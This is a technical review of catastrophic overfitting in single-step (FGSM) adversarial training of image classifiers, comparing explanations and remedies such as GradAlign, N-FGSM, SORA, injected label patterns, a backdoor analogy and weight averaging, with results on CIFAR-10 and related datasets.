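In one FGSM run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 and PGD accuracy dropped from 40.1% to zero in the same epoch. Until then, the average loss under PGD had been at most 5% higher than under FGSM, so an attack with one step had been nearly as strong as one with many.

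FGSM training starts well because untrained networks have well-aligned gradients. A randomly initialized ResNet-18 had a gradient alignment of 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that initial alignment is at least 0.5 for one-layer networks with very many filters and image patches.

### A failure traced to one filter

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same failure in a network small enough to inspect, with a single layer of four 3×3 filters. They trained it using FGSM at 10/255, and its robustness collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had turned into a version of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that also amplifies fine noise. That filter and the weights carrying its output grew much larger, while the other filters did not.

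A ReLU follows each filter, passing positive values on and replacing negative ones with zero. On a clean image, the noisy filter's output was mostly negative, so most positions contributed nothing to the gradient. Slight random noise made nearly half the outputs positive, so a different set of positions determined the gradient.

In the simplified case of one filter whose outgoing weights are equal in size, the alignment is the number of positions active on both images divided by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positions active on the clean and noisy images. Suppose 4 positions are active on the clean image and 50 on the noisy one. If all 4 are also active on the noisy image, the alignment is 4/√200, or 0.28. If only 2 are, it is 0.14.

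Setting the filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. This is strong evidence that the filter made the loss more nonlinear in this small network. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters that were responsible.

### GradAlign

A falling alignment could be a cause of the collapse or just another symptom. To intervene on it, Andriushchenko and Flammarion left the FGSM attack unchanged and added a penalty, GradAlign, to the training loss:

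$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The number λ sets the penalty's strength. At 8/255, robust accuracy averaged 47.58% with GradAlign and 0.02% without it. The penalty made training about three times slower because the code has to differentiate through a gradient.

They also tried a penalty on large gradients and CURE, which penalizes differences between the gradients at the original and attacked images. Both penalties and GradAlign prevented the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255, robust accuracy was 28.88% with GradAlign, 25.38% with CURE and 13.64% (standard deviation 11.2 points) with the penalty on gradient size. Only GradAlign ignores gradient size altogether, so keeping the gradient's direction steady seems to matter more at large budgets than keeping the gradient small.

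The right strength for the GradAlign penalty, λ, depends on the other training settings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found no collapse with GradAlign at 8/255 when training for up to 200 epochs. *Make Some Noise* reports that GradAlign's default λ of 0.2 did not prevent collapse under a different long schedule, and that λ had to be raised to 0.632.

### Distorted decision boundaries

Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, examined how a network classifies points along the attack direction, whereas alignment compares gradients at random nearby points. They took the images that the network classifies correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, and defined distortion as the share of these that it misclassifies somewhere in between. They checked 100 points for each image.

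The 200-epoch run used random-start FGSM with 10-level steps. Distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as PGD-7 accuracy fell. Robustness returned from about epoch 45, while distortion was absent, but disappeared permanently after epoch 72 as distortion rose again. Networks trained with PGD-2 or with TRADES (which penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images) never showed distortion.

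Kim and colleagues concluded that the perturbation's fixed length, not its direction, causes the loss of robustness. Their method tests several points along the FGSM direction and trains on the nearest one that the network misclassifies. In the invented example above, it would choose a point on the way up the hump, where the network has already started to make mistakes.

This method did less well in later tests. In *Make Some Noise*, it had 33.01% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 46.08% for random-start FGSM, and it collapsed at large budgets even with twice as many test points. The same experiments tested a much cruder method, which skips the search and multiplies the perturbation by a random factor between 0 and 1. The cruder method avoided collapse at every budget tested and was more robust on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

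Varying the length therefore seems to help even without a search for the harmful length. But it isn't essential, because PGD-10 worked in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment even though every value was pushed to the edge of the budget.

### More noise and longer perturbations

*Make Some Noise* also challenges the explanation based on length. Its method, N-FGSM, adds noise η to the image, takes a full FGSM step from there, and does not clip the result back to the budget around the original image:

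$$x_{\text{train}}=x+\eta+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}[-k,k]^d$$

By default, N-FGSM's step size α equals the budget and its noise range k is twice the budget. At a budget of 8/255, the noise changes a pixel value by up to 16 levels and the attack step adds up to 8 more, for a maximum of 24. If the noise and the sign of the gradient are independent, the typical change is √(16²/3 + 8²), or 12.2 levels. Plain FGSM changes each value by 8 levels, so if the length of the perturbation alone caused the collapse, N-FGSM should fail.

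It reached 48.12% robust accuracy without collapsing, almost the same as GradAlign's 48.14% in the same experiments, and used a third of the compute. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 80.58% compared with GradAlign's 81.90%.

Leaving out the clipping matters because clipping can erase the attack's effect when the noise is wide. Suppose the limit is 8 levels, the noise raises a value by 14 and the attack adds 8. Clipping reduces the total from 22 to 8, but it would also have reduced the noise alone to 8, so the attack makes no difference to that value.

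Larger steps need more noise. With noise of up to 8 levels, robust accuracy was 49.68% at a step size of 10 levels and zero at 12. Training with larger steps and no noise also collapsed, and training with noise but no attack gave no significant robustness against larger perturbations.

The two accounts of perturbation length may be compatible. A short perturbation can stay within the region where the loss is nearly linear, and strong noise may enlarge that region. In support of the second idea, *Make Some Noise* found that networks trained with N-FGSM had a smooth loss surface similar to that of networks trained with GradAlign.

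### Attacks that lower the loss

After a collapse, some training attacks produce images with a lower loss than the originals. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Lin, Yu and Liu on these abnormal adversarial examples. They become more common in a collapse, which helps explain how FGSM accuracy can rise above clean accuracy. Lin, Yu and Liu's remedy, AAER, adds a penalty that discourages them.

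Training on abnormal examples probably makes the distortion worse, but may not start it. When Teymourian and colleagues tracked several warning signs during one FGSM run, the share of abnormal examples changed later than gradient alignment did.

Another remedy, ZeroGrad, does not perturb the pixels with the smallest gradients, because the signs of those gradients can flip after a tiny change in the image. In the *Make Some Noise* comparison, ZeroGrad consistently avoided collapse once tuned and reached 47.08% robust accuracy at 8/255. With training at 16/255 and testing still at 8/255, it reached 45.63%, while random-start FGSM scored 0%. But at large test budgets it was less robust than GradAlign and N-FGSM.

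### Larger budgets and a second attack step

Doubling the budget to 16/255 separates the methods more clearly. The table gives Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five seeds, with standard deviations for robust accuracy. "Free" training uses one backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, and here it repeats each batch eight times.

| Training method at 16/255 | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 accuracy |
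|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 73.76% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 72.18% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| Free training | 48.10% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| PGD-2 | 68.65% | 9.92 ± 14.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 58.46% | 28.88 ± 0.70% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 61.38% | 29.80 ± 0.42% |
| PGD-10 | 60.28% | 33.24 ± 0.52% |

The standard deviation for PGD-2 is larger than its mean, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. For example, three runs at zero and two at 25% would give almost the same figures. SVHN at 12/255 showed a similar pattern, with 14.30 ± 13.34% for PGD-2 and 31.26 ± 0.24% for PGD-2 with GradAlign.

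Step length is a likely reason. At 16/255, each of the two PGD steps moves 8 levels, as far as the full FGSM step at 8/255, where training collapses. At 8/255, the PGD-2 steps are only 4 levels long, and training reached 48.43% without collapsing. The ten-step attack at 16/255 moves 3.2 levels per step. Extra steps therefore reduce the risk by shortening the distance over which each gradient has to be reliable, but a large enough budget can make the steps too long again.

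The robustness gained at 16/255 also holds under AutoAttack, a stronger test. In *Make Some Noise*, networks trained with N-FGSM kept 19.0% accuracy under this attack and those trained with GradAlign kept 18.4%, compared with 0% for FGSM.

ImageNet results are less consistent. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's random-start run collapsed to 0.1% after about three epochs, while plain FGSM reached 20.6%. *Make Some Noise* reports the reverse, with 16.49% for the random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. The disagreement may be due to chance, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that repeating their ImageNet runs over several seeds would have taken too much computation. A random start clearly helps on CIFAR-10, but these results do not show that it also helps on ImageNet.

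### Label information

FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so its perturbations can carry information about that label. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that a network can learn to read the label from the perturbation, and calls this self-fitting. Eventually, the prediction depends mostly on the perturbation and less on the object in the image.

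The paper's test gives each image a random label, computes the FGSM perturbation for that label, and measures how often the collapsed network then predicts that label. An ordinary attack on the label "dog" should make "dog" less likely. If the network predicts "dog" for a picture of a ship after such an attack, it is inferring the label from the perturbation.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (ICCV 2025) adds that, after a collapse, a perturbation made for one image can carry some of that image's label information to another. The proposed method, LIET, is designed to remove this information during training.

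Self-fitting would explain the rise in FGSM accuracy, since the attack would be giving the network information about the label. It is less clear whether self-fitting starts the collapse, because tests on networks that have already collapsed can show that they use label information, but not when they began to use it.

### SORA

Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network with FGSM perturbations of many sizes, including negative ones, which move against the gradient. Accuracy was low at +2 and −6 levels but high at −2 and +6. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network has fitted particular perturbation sizes.

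Their warning signal, PertAlign, is the cosine similarity between the gradient at the attack's starting point and the gradient at the attacked image. Training already computes the first gradient to build the attack, and obtaining the second during the weight update takes almost no extra computation. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. GradAlign's measure fell at the same time but requires extra computation.

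SORA uses similar information to choose the step size for the next batch:

$$\alpha^*=\min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)\quad\text{for } v<1$$

Here v is a running average that compares the slope of the loss at the attacked image with the slope at the start. It equals 1 if the loss is linear. At a budget of 8/255, the step is α₀ = 5.1 levels when v is 0, 10.2 when v is 0.5, and the maximum of 16 when v is above about 0.68. For each colour value, the code then draws a random step between zero and α*.

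On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step size in all but a few early batches, so its adjustment had almost no effect. The adjustment mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where the step size kept changing. SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack there, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM and 1.89% for AAER. The gap was far smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA reached 18.56%, N-FGSM 15.52% and AAER 17.18%.

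These comparisons used one fixed configuration per method, which could disadvantage the older methods. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without doing significantly worse on other datasets. A fix that appears complete on CIFAR-10 may therefore depend on how close to linear the loss function stays on that dataset.

Their PathMNIST experiments give only limited support to the idea that varying the step size matters most. Removing the random draw, which varies the step size below a calculated maximum, lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the calculated maximum lowered it to 17.23%.

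Researchers are still proposing remedies. In one of these papers, *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also note that training for robustness lowers clean accuracy, and lowers it more as the perturbation budget grows.

### Causes and cures

Most of these experiments hold the network, data and schedule fixed, so they show that changing the attack can cause or prevent a collapse. A successful remedy is much weaker evidence about why the collapse happens. Early stopping is the extreme case, because it keeps a network that is still robust without affecting the cause of the collapse.

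Most remedies also change several things at once. A random start shortens the perturbation, varies its length and moves the point where the attack computes the gradient. N-FGSM lengthens the perturbation but has the same other two effects. GradAlign is a cleaner test of curvature because it leaves the attack unchanged, but its penalty acts on the weights throughout training and could have other effects.

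The best-supported explanation is that one-step training works only while the gradient at the starting point predicts the loss at the end of the step well. Smaller steps, gradient penalties and stronger noise can all help preserve that condition. This explanation accounts less well for why a network can meet the condition for thousands of steps and then suddenly stop.

The attack may fail for a different reason with other kinds of perturbation. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against $l_0$ Bounded Perturbations*, studied attacks that limit how many pixels change instead of how much each one changes. They attribute collapse in this setting to one-step attacks perturbing poorly chosen pixels, and report that remedies designed for other kinds of perturbation do not properly solve it.

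Training with a weak attack also does not always cause a collapse. *Make Some Noise* reports that training with plain FGSM at 8/255 reduced PreActResNet-18 to 0% robust accuracy, but VGG-16, an older network design, kept 44.0% and collapsed only at 10/255. The dataset may matter too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's random-start FGSM runs at 8/255 averaged 45.10% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on SVHN, although the SVHN runs were shorter and used a lower learning rate.

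## Experiments that change the training data

CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which property of the images matters. Editing the images of one dataset in a known way, while keeping the attack, network and schedule fixed, is more informative. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, added a faint pattern to every image that identified its label. This made FGSM training collapse at budgets where it normally works.

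### A pattern that reveals the label

A feature, in this literature, is any property of an image that helps to predict its class. It is robust if it still helps after an attack. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suspected that a collapse lets a network reach high accuracy without learning robust features, which are harder to learn. Nobody can cleanly separate robust from non-robust features in real photographs, so they added a feature whose strength they could control:

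$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y)$$

Here x is the image, y is its label, and v(y) is a fixed pattern for that class, with every entry equal to +1 or −1. β sets the pattern's strength. If the entry for one pixel is +1 for dogs and −1 for ships, then with β = 8 levels, a value of 100 becomes 108 in a picture of a dog and 92 in a picture of a ship. All training and test images of a class get the same pattern.

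Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues built the patterns from the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. They took the smoothest waves, one per class, and rounded their entries to ±1. Photographs also contain a lot of smooth variation in brightness, so the patterns overlap with the images' existing content.

This overlap determines how useful a pattern of a given strength is. In a simplified case with two classes, the pattern adds β along some direction for one class and subtracts β for the other. The original images already vary along that direction, by at most γ either way. A classifier that reads only this direction is right on every clean image if β is greater than γ. To withstand every perturbation of length ε as well, it needs β to be at least ε + γ. There is therefore a range,

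$$\gamma<\beta<\epsilon+\gamma,$$

in which the pattern is enough for perfect clean accuracy but not for robustness. If γ is 3 and ε is 6, the range runs from 3 to 9.

### Collapse at budgets that are otherwise safe

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 with plain FGSM for 30 epochs and measured robust accuracy with PGD-50 and ten restarts, averaging over three seeds. Without the patterns, training at 4/255 and 6/255 did not collapse. With them, the outcome at these budgets depended on the pattern's strength:

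- When β was far below the budget, robust accuracy was about the same as on ordinary CIFAR-10.
- When β was close to the budget, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.
- When β was far above the budget, robust accuracy was high, because the pattern alone was enough to classify attacked images.

With a budget of 2/255, training did not collapse at any strength. At 8/255 it collapsed at most strengths, which is unsurprising because plain FGSM also collapses at that budget.

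They repeated the experiment with other images, patterns and kinds of perturbation, each time at a budget where unmodified images were safe.

| What changed | Budget | Pattern strength at which training collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 5/255 | Slightly below the budget |
| SVHN images | 4/255 | Close to the budget |
| TinyImageNet images (200 classes) | 6/255 | 7/255 to 8/255 |
| Random patterns on CIFAR-10 | 6/255 | Close to the budget |
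| Perturbations limited by Euclidean length, on CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | Close to the budget |

Training with the patterns also collapsed on CIFAR-10 with a much wider network, WideResNet-28-10, and on ImageNet-100. With Euclidean perturbations, nothing collapsed at a budget of 1, so the effect needed a larger budget.

On ImageNet-100, even PGD failed to find adversarial examples after the collapse, although AutoAttack showed that the networks were not robust. Monitoring that run with PGD would therefore have missed the collapse. On the other datasets, PGD-50 and AutoAttack agreed.

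### Which features the network uses

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested what the networks had learned using three versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. One had the same patterns as the training images, one had no patterns, and one had the patterns swapped between classes, so that a picture of a dog might carry the ship pattern. A network that relies on the pattern will classify that picture as a ship.

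With β = 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, ordinary training produced a network that had learned almost nothing but the patterns: it was almost perfect when they were correct, no better than chance when they were absent, and almost always wrong when they were swapped. PGD training produced a network that used both the patterns and the rest of the image. It did best with the correct patterns but still beat chance when they were absent or swapped.

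The network trained with FGSM behaved like a PGD-trained network until around epoch 8, when it collapsed and began to behave like an ordinarily trained one. Its accuracy dropped on images without the patterns and on images with swapped patterns, while its clean accuracy with the correct patterns stayed high.

In another control, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed each image's component along the pattern directions before adding the pattern, so that the image and the pattern no longer overlapped. None of the earlier combinations of pattern strength and perturbation budget then caused a collapse. An easy feature that reveals the label is therefore not enough by itself; it also has to interact with the rest of the image.

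This control does not fully isolate the effect of the overlap, because subtracting the smoothest waves removes a good deal of the photograph's content as well. The random patterns are also slightly awkward for the explanation. They should overlap with photographs much less than smooth patterns do, yet they caused a collapse too, so a small overlap must be enough.

### From features to curvature

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose that training collapses in three stages:

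1. The pattern is easy to learn but does not withstand the attack, so adversarial training pushes the network to combine it with harder features from the picture.
2. Combining them requires a more nonlinear function, which makes the loss curve more sharply around each image.
3. Eventually the loss curves so much that FGSM no longer finds harmful perturbations. The harder features then stop reducing the training loss, and the network returns to relying on the pattern.

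They measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, averaged over 100 training images:

$$\bar\lambda_{\max}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{n=1}^{100}\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2 L(\theta,\tilde{x}_n,y_n)\big)$$

High curvature means the gradient changes quickly in at least one direction, which makes the linear approximation behind FGSM less accurate. Curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD in the first epochs. It then levelled off under PGD, but under FGSM it jumped around epoch 8 and finished about 100 times higher. With the overlap removed, curvature stayed low under both attacks.

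The early rise in curvature under PGD suggests that higher curvature is a normal part of learning to be robust on these images and does not come from a fault in FGSM. To check what the networks were learning during training, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal outputs to classify the original images. Under PGD, the accuracy of these classifiers rose along with curvature. Under FGSM, it rose at a similar rate until the collapse and then declined.

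The FGSM perturbations changed at the same time as the collapse. Before it, they partly followed the injected patterns, as a useful attack on that feature should. Afterwards, they looked like fine-grained noise and matched the patterns no better than random vectors, even though the network now depended almost entirely on the patterns.

The second stage has the least direct support. Curvature and feature learning rise together, but none of these experiments raised one while holding the other fixed. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that such a trade-off can exist in a constructed example, whose structure photographs may or may not share. In the example, a single number separates two classes by a thin margin, and whether a certain group of bits has an even or odd sum provides a second, more robust clue. A linear classifier can use the number to label clean data accurately, but no linear classifier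 is robust. A robust classifier does exist, but it has to combine the number with the nonlinear clue from the bits.

They argue that features are the likely main cause of catastrophic overfitting in general. On unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255, curvature followed the same course: it rose early under both attacks, then exploded only under FGSM. GradAlign and N-FGSM, which prevent collapse on ordinary images, also prevented it on the modified ones, although they needed stronger settings for some pattern strengths. These results are consistent with a shared mechanism. But the injected pattern predicts the label perfectly, and no known feature of CIFAR-10 does, so the experiment is better evidence that features can cause a collapse than that they usually do.

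### Removing fine detail

Editing the training images in a way that does not depend on their labels can prevent a collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues filtered the highest frequencies out of CIFAR-10 images before training. At a perturbation size of 8/255, this raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.6% to 81.1%. Removing only a few of the highest frequencies was enough. The same filter barely affected PGD training, where robust accuracy fell from 50.6% to 49.7%.

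At 16/255, FGSM training collapsed however many frequencies the filter removed. They found the same limit in a remedy by Grabinski and colleagues that filters out fine detail inside the network, which gave 45.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 0.0% at 16/255. Fine detail therefore contributes to the collapse on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, but it cannot be the only cause. The smooth injected patterns also suggest that there are other causes, since they caused collapses without adding much fine detail.

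### Images with large gradients

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* varied which CIFAR-10 images were used for training, without editing the images themselves. It sorted the training images by gradient norm, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the pixels. To get a stable ranking, it trained a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs with random-start FGSM, using a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, which did not cause a collapse. It then averaged each image's gradient norm at the random starting point over all epochs.

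They then trained new networks on the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with the smallest norms, or on the same shares with the largest. Every network received the same number of training steps, and each of the ten classes made up 9% to 11% of every group. With a step size of 10 levels, no network collapsed. As the step size grew, the networks trained on the images with the largest norms collapsed first.

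The same thing happened with ATTA, which reuses each image's perturbation in the next epoch. At a budget of 12/255 with steps of 15 or 18 levels, training collapsed on the large-norm groups but not on the small-norm groups. The researchers also trained on the whole dataset with a 14-level step. In that run, the loss surface became distorted first for the tenth of images with the largest norms, with the highest loss partway through the permitted region.

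These experiments hold the number of updates and the class balance fixed, but gradient norm probably correlates with other properties of the images. Images with large gradients may be harder to classify, or may contain more of the features that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues consider dangerous. Sorting images by gradient norm cannot separate these possibilities.

The adaptive step size tests the idea more directly, because it uses every image and changes only how far the attack moves each one. For image i in epoch j, the method, ATAS, sets the step to

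$$\alpha_i^j=\frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v_i^j}}$$

where v is a running average of the squared gradient norm, and γ and c are constants (this γ is unrelated to the overlap above). On CIFAR-10, c is 0.01 and γ/c is 16 levels. An image with a gradient norm near zero gets a step of almost 16 levels, one with a norm of 0.01 gets 8 levels, and one with a norm of 0.03 gets 4.

Adding adaptive steps to random-start FGSM eliminated the collapse, even though the average step was 10.8 levels, longer than the fixed 8-level step it replaced. This is good evidence that step length matters more for some images than for others. The full method also starts from the previous epoch's perturbation, as ATTA does. On WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, the method reached 48.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.84% for ATTA, 51.27% for PGD-10 training and 0.00% for random-start FGSM.

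### Collapse as a backdoor

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same label. The trained network then assigns that label to any image with the mark and classifies other images normally. "Unlearnable" data is a variation in which the owner of a dataset perturbs every image but keeps the correct labels. A network trained on it learns the perturbations and does badly on clean images. The injected patterns of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues are similar, except that the test images carry them too.

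Zhao and colleagues proposed in April 2026 that catastrophic overfitting is a weak form of learning from unlearnable data. In their account, the trigger is what the FGSM perturbations for one class have in common. The attack derives this trigger from the network's own gradients and adds it to the training images, and the network learns to recognise it.

Their main test discourages shared perturbations. The code keeps a running average of the gradient signs for each class, and a penalty term in the training loss favors perturbations that differ from that average. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a budget of 16/255, random-start FGSM finished with 14.76% accuracy under AutoAttack with the penalty and 0% without it. FGSM-MEP, which starts from perturbations accumulated over earlier epochs, finished with 22.19% with the penalty and 0.08% without it, but needed a penalty 100 times stronger. Results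 were similar on CIFAR-100 and with a second network.

Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the triggers exist. The penalty may instead work by making perturbations more varied, or by changing the gradients in some other way.

The random-label test in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* is more direct because it measures whether a network can predict a label from the perturbation. After a collapse at 16/255, the network predicted the random label for more than 90% of images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. At 8/255, this rate peaked at only about 40%.

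The same researchers looked for the part of the network responsible for the collapse. In a ResNet-18 that had collapsed at 8/255, they removed the one first-layer channel, out of 64, whose output varied most. FGSM accuracy fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by 0.4 points. The same operation before the collapse lowered FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points. When they continued training the collapsed network without the channel, it regained its robustness for some epochs. A backdoored network should behave like this, with one part responding to the trigger and another handling ordinary images.

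*Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024), an earlier paper by three of the researchers behind the backdoor account, tested a penalty that changed how much the network's internal activations differed between clean and attacked images. Adding the penalty could either cause a collapse or reduce it.

### Repairs borrowed from backdoor defences

If a collapsed network has learned a trigger, methods for removing backdoors should help. Zhao and colleagues waited for a collapse, trained the network on clean images for one epoch, and then resumed FGSM training. With random-start FGSM at 16/255, updating all the weights during the clean epoch kept all three runs stable, with a final accuracy of 15.11% under AutoAttack. Updating only some layers failed in all three runs. Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return even after a successful repair, because training still uses the attack that produced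 the trigger.

Their longer-lasting remedy penalises weights whose size is unusually far from their layer's average. It kept all three random-start runs stable and gave 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as fine-tuning. The researchers also used it to test the analogy in reverse, by applying this remedy for collapse to unlearnable data. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on images perturbed with one pattern per class.

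| Training method | Perturbation of 4/255 | Perturbation of 6/255 | Perturbation of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.50% | 10.05% | 9.85% |
| Ordinary training with the weight penalty | 86.71% | 86.48% | 46.57% |
| Adversarial training | 86.95% | 86.89% | 86.32% |

The penalty works as well as adversarial training at the two smaller sizes, in less than half the time, but does much worse at 8/255. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a classifier can link a stronger pattern to the label without any unusual weights. If so, unusual weights are common when a classifier learns a trigger, but not necessary.

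The analogy is also weak because a backdoor trigger is normally a fixed pattern, while FGSM perturbations change whenever the weights change. If the analogy held, the perturbations for a class should also be unusually alike in FGSM training, but Zhao and colleagues found them less alike than in PGD training, which does not collapse in this way. They argue that PGD finds more meaningful directions, which images of the same class naturally share. They also found that the distributions of perturbations for different classes were distinct before a collapse but overlapped afterwards. This overlap would be unlikely if each class had a strong trigger, and Zhao and colleagues accept that the shared part of the perturbations is small in FGSM-MEP.

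Zhao and colleagues disagree with Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, who call the perturbations after a collapse meaningless. The random-label test supports Zhao and colleagues at 16/255, since a network could not recover random labels from meaningless noise. Their case is weaker at 8/255. The network's success on that test also kept growing after the collapse, so the network may learn to recover labels from perturbations once FGSM has already failed. A decisive experiment would extract the supposed triggers and use them to cause a collapse deliberately, which Zhao and colleagues leave to future work.

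### Implications for augmentation

Changing only the training data can determine whether a run collapses. Augmentation also changes the images but not the attack, so it could plausibly have the same effect. However, the injected pattern is a poor model of AutoAugment, which chooses its operations independently of the label and so cannot give each class its own pattern. The filtering experiment is a closer match because it treats all classes alike, but it prevented a collapse. Attributing a collapse to AutoAugment from these results would require evidence that its operations make some non-robust feature easier to use or increase gradient norms, which none of these experiments measured.

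Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) tested augmentation in one-step training in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*. They noticed that when a network's robustness collapses, it suddenly becomes confident about many training images. Halfway through training on CIFAR-10, they began either removing every image whose clean loss was below 2.0 or augmenting it repeatedly until its loss rose above that level. The threshold is loose, since an image falls below it whenever the network gives the correct class a probability above about 13.5%. They used RandAugment and AugMix, which blends several randomly edited copies of an image. All runs used random-start FGSM at 8/255, and the scores are averages over three seeds.

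| Treatment of the training images | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Low-loss images removed | 47.09% | 17.10% | 7.65% |
| AugMix on all images | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Repeated AugMix on low-loss images | 45.15% | 41.16% | 0.00% |
| RandAugment on all images | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Repeated RandAugment on low-loss images | 50.10% | 42.53% | 21.38% |

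Most of the apparent benefit of removing images under PGD-20 disappears under AutoAttack, which is a stronger test. Repeated augmentation helps under both tests on CIFAR-10. This result seems at odds with the gradient-norm experiments, where images with small gradients were safer to train on, because images with a low loss usually have small gradients.

The table shows that the same operations can fail to prevent a collapse when applied to every image but prevent one when applied repeatedly to selected images. The effect of a recipe on robustness therefore can't be predicted just from whether it includes RandAugment or AutoAugment. Because the runs with flips and crops collapsed anyway, the table can't show whether augmentation causes collapses.

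## Measurements of the weights during a collapse

Experiments that change the attack or the images compare complete training runs, so they reveal little about what happens inside a network as it loses its robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan follows individual runs through the collapse and argues that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so nothing in training brings them back.

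### Paired checkpoints

Pan trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, using three seeds. Every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch, the code saved the current weights θ and their running average θ′, which had a decay τ of 0.9995. The training settings came from Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares about twenty fast training methods.

The network lost most of its robustness between two consecutive checkpoints. The table compares the weights at those checkpoints with the weight average. Throughout the collapse, the average stayed within the ranges shown.

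| Measurement | Weights before | Weights 100 batches later | Weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

A cosine of zero means that FGSM perturbations no longer pointed in the direction of those PGD found. The FGSM examples had become almost as easy to classify as unaltered images, so training resembled ordinary training, which probably explains why clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Short PGD attacks also failed on the collapsed network, so its PGD-3 accuracy of 86% overstated its robustness.

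The weight average stayed steady over one such interval, which is only weak evidence that it resists the collapse. With a decay of 0.9995, weights from before the interval still make up 95% of the average 100 batches later, so the average could hardly have changed.

Pan examined longer records, the benchmark's logs of 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed. In seven of them, the averaged network did not collapse during the 100 epochs of training, and in the other four it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the network itself. On CIFAR-100, the averaged network collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the timing, 1 to 29 epochs after the network itself.

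Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, had already found that averaging the weights is not enough by itself to preserve robustness. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM for 110 epochs, and the ordinary weight average finished with 0.0% PGD-10 accuracy. They then left out of the average the batches on which the attack seemed weak, judged by comparing the network's accuracy on attacked and clean images. This selective average finished with 51.26% accuracy under PGD-10 and 46.53% under AutoAttack. An average can therefore preserve robustness, but only if few of its weights come from after the collapse.

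### The batch-normalisation condition

The batch-normalisation statistics stored with the averaged weights are out of date, and an averaged network tested with them scores no better than chance. Pan therefore recalculated the statistics from 4,096 training images before every test in the checkpoint study, and says that the effect disappears without this step.

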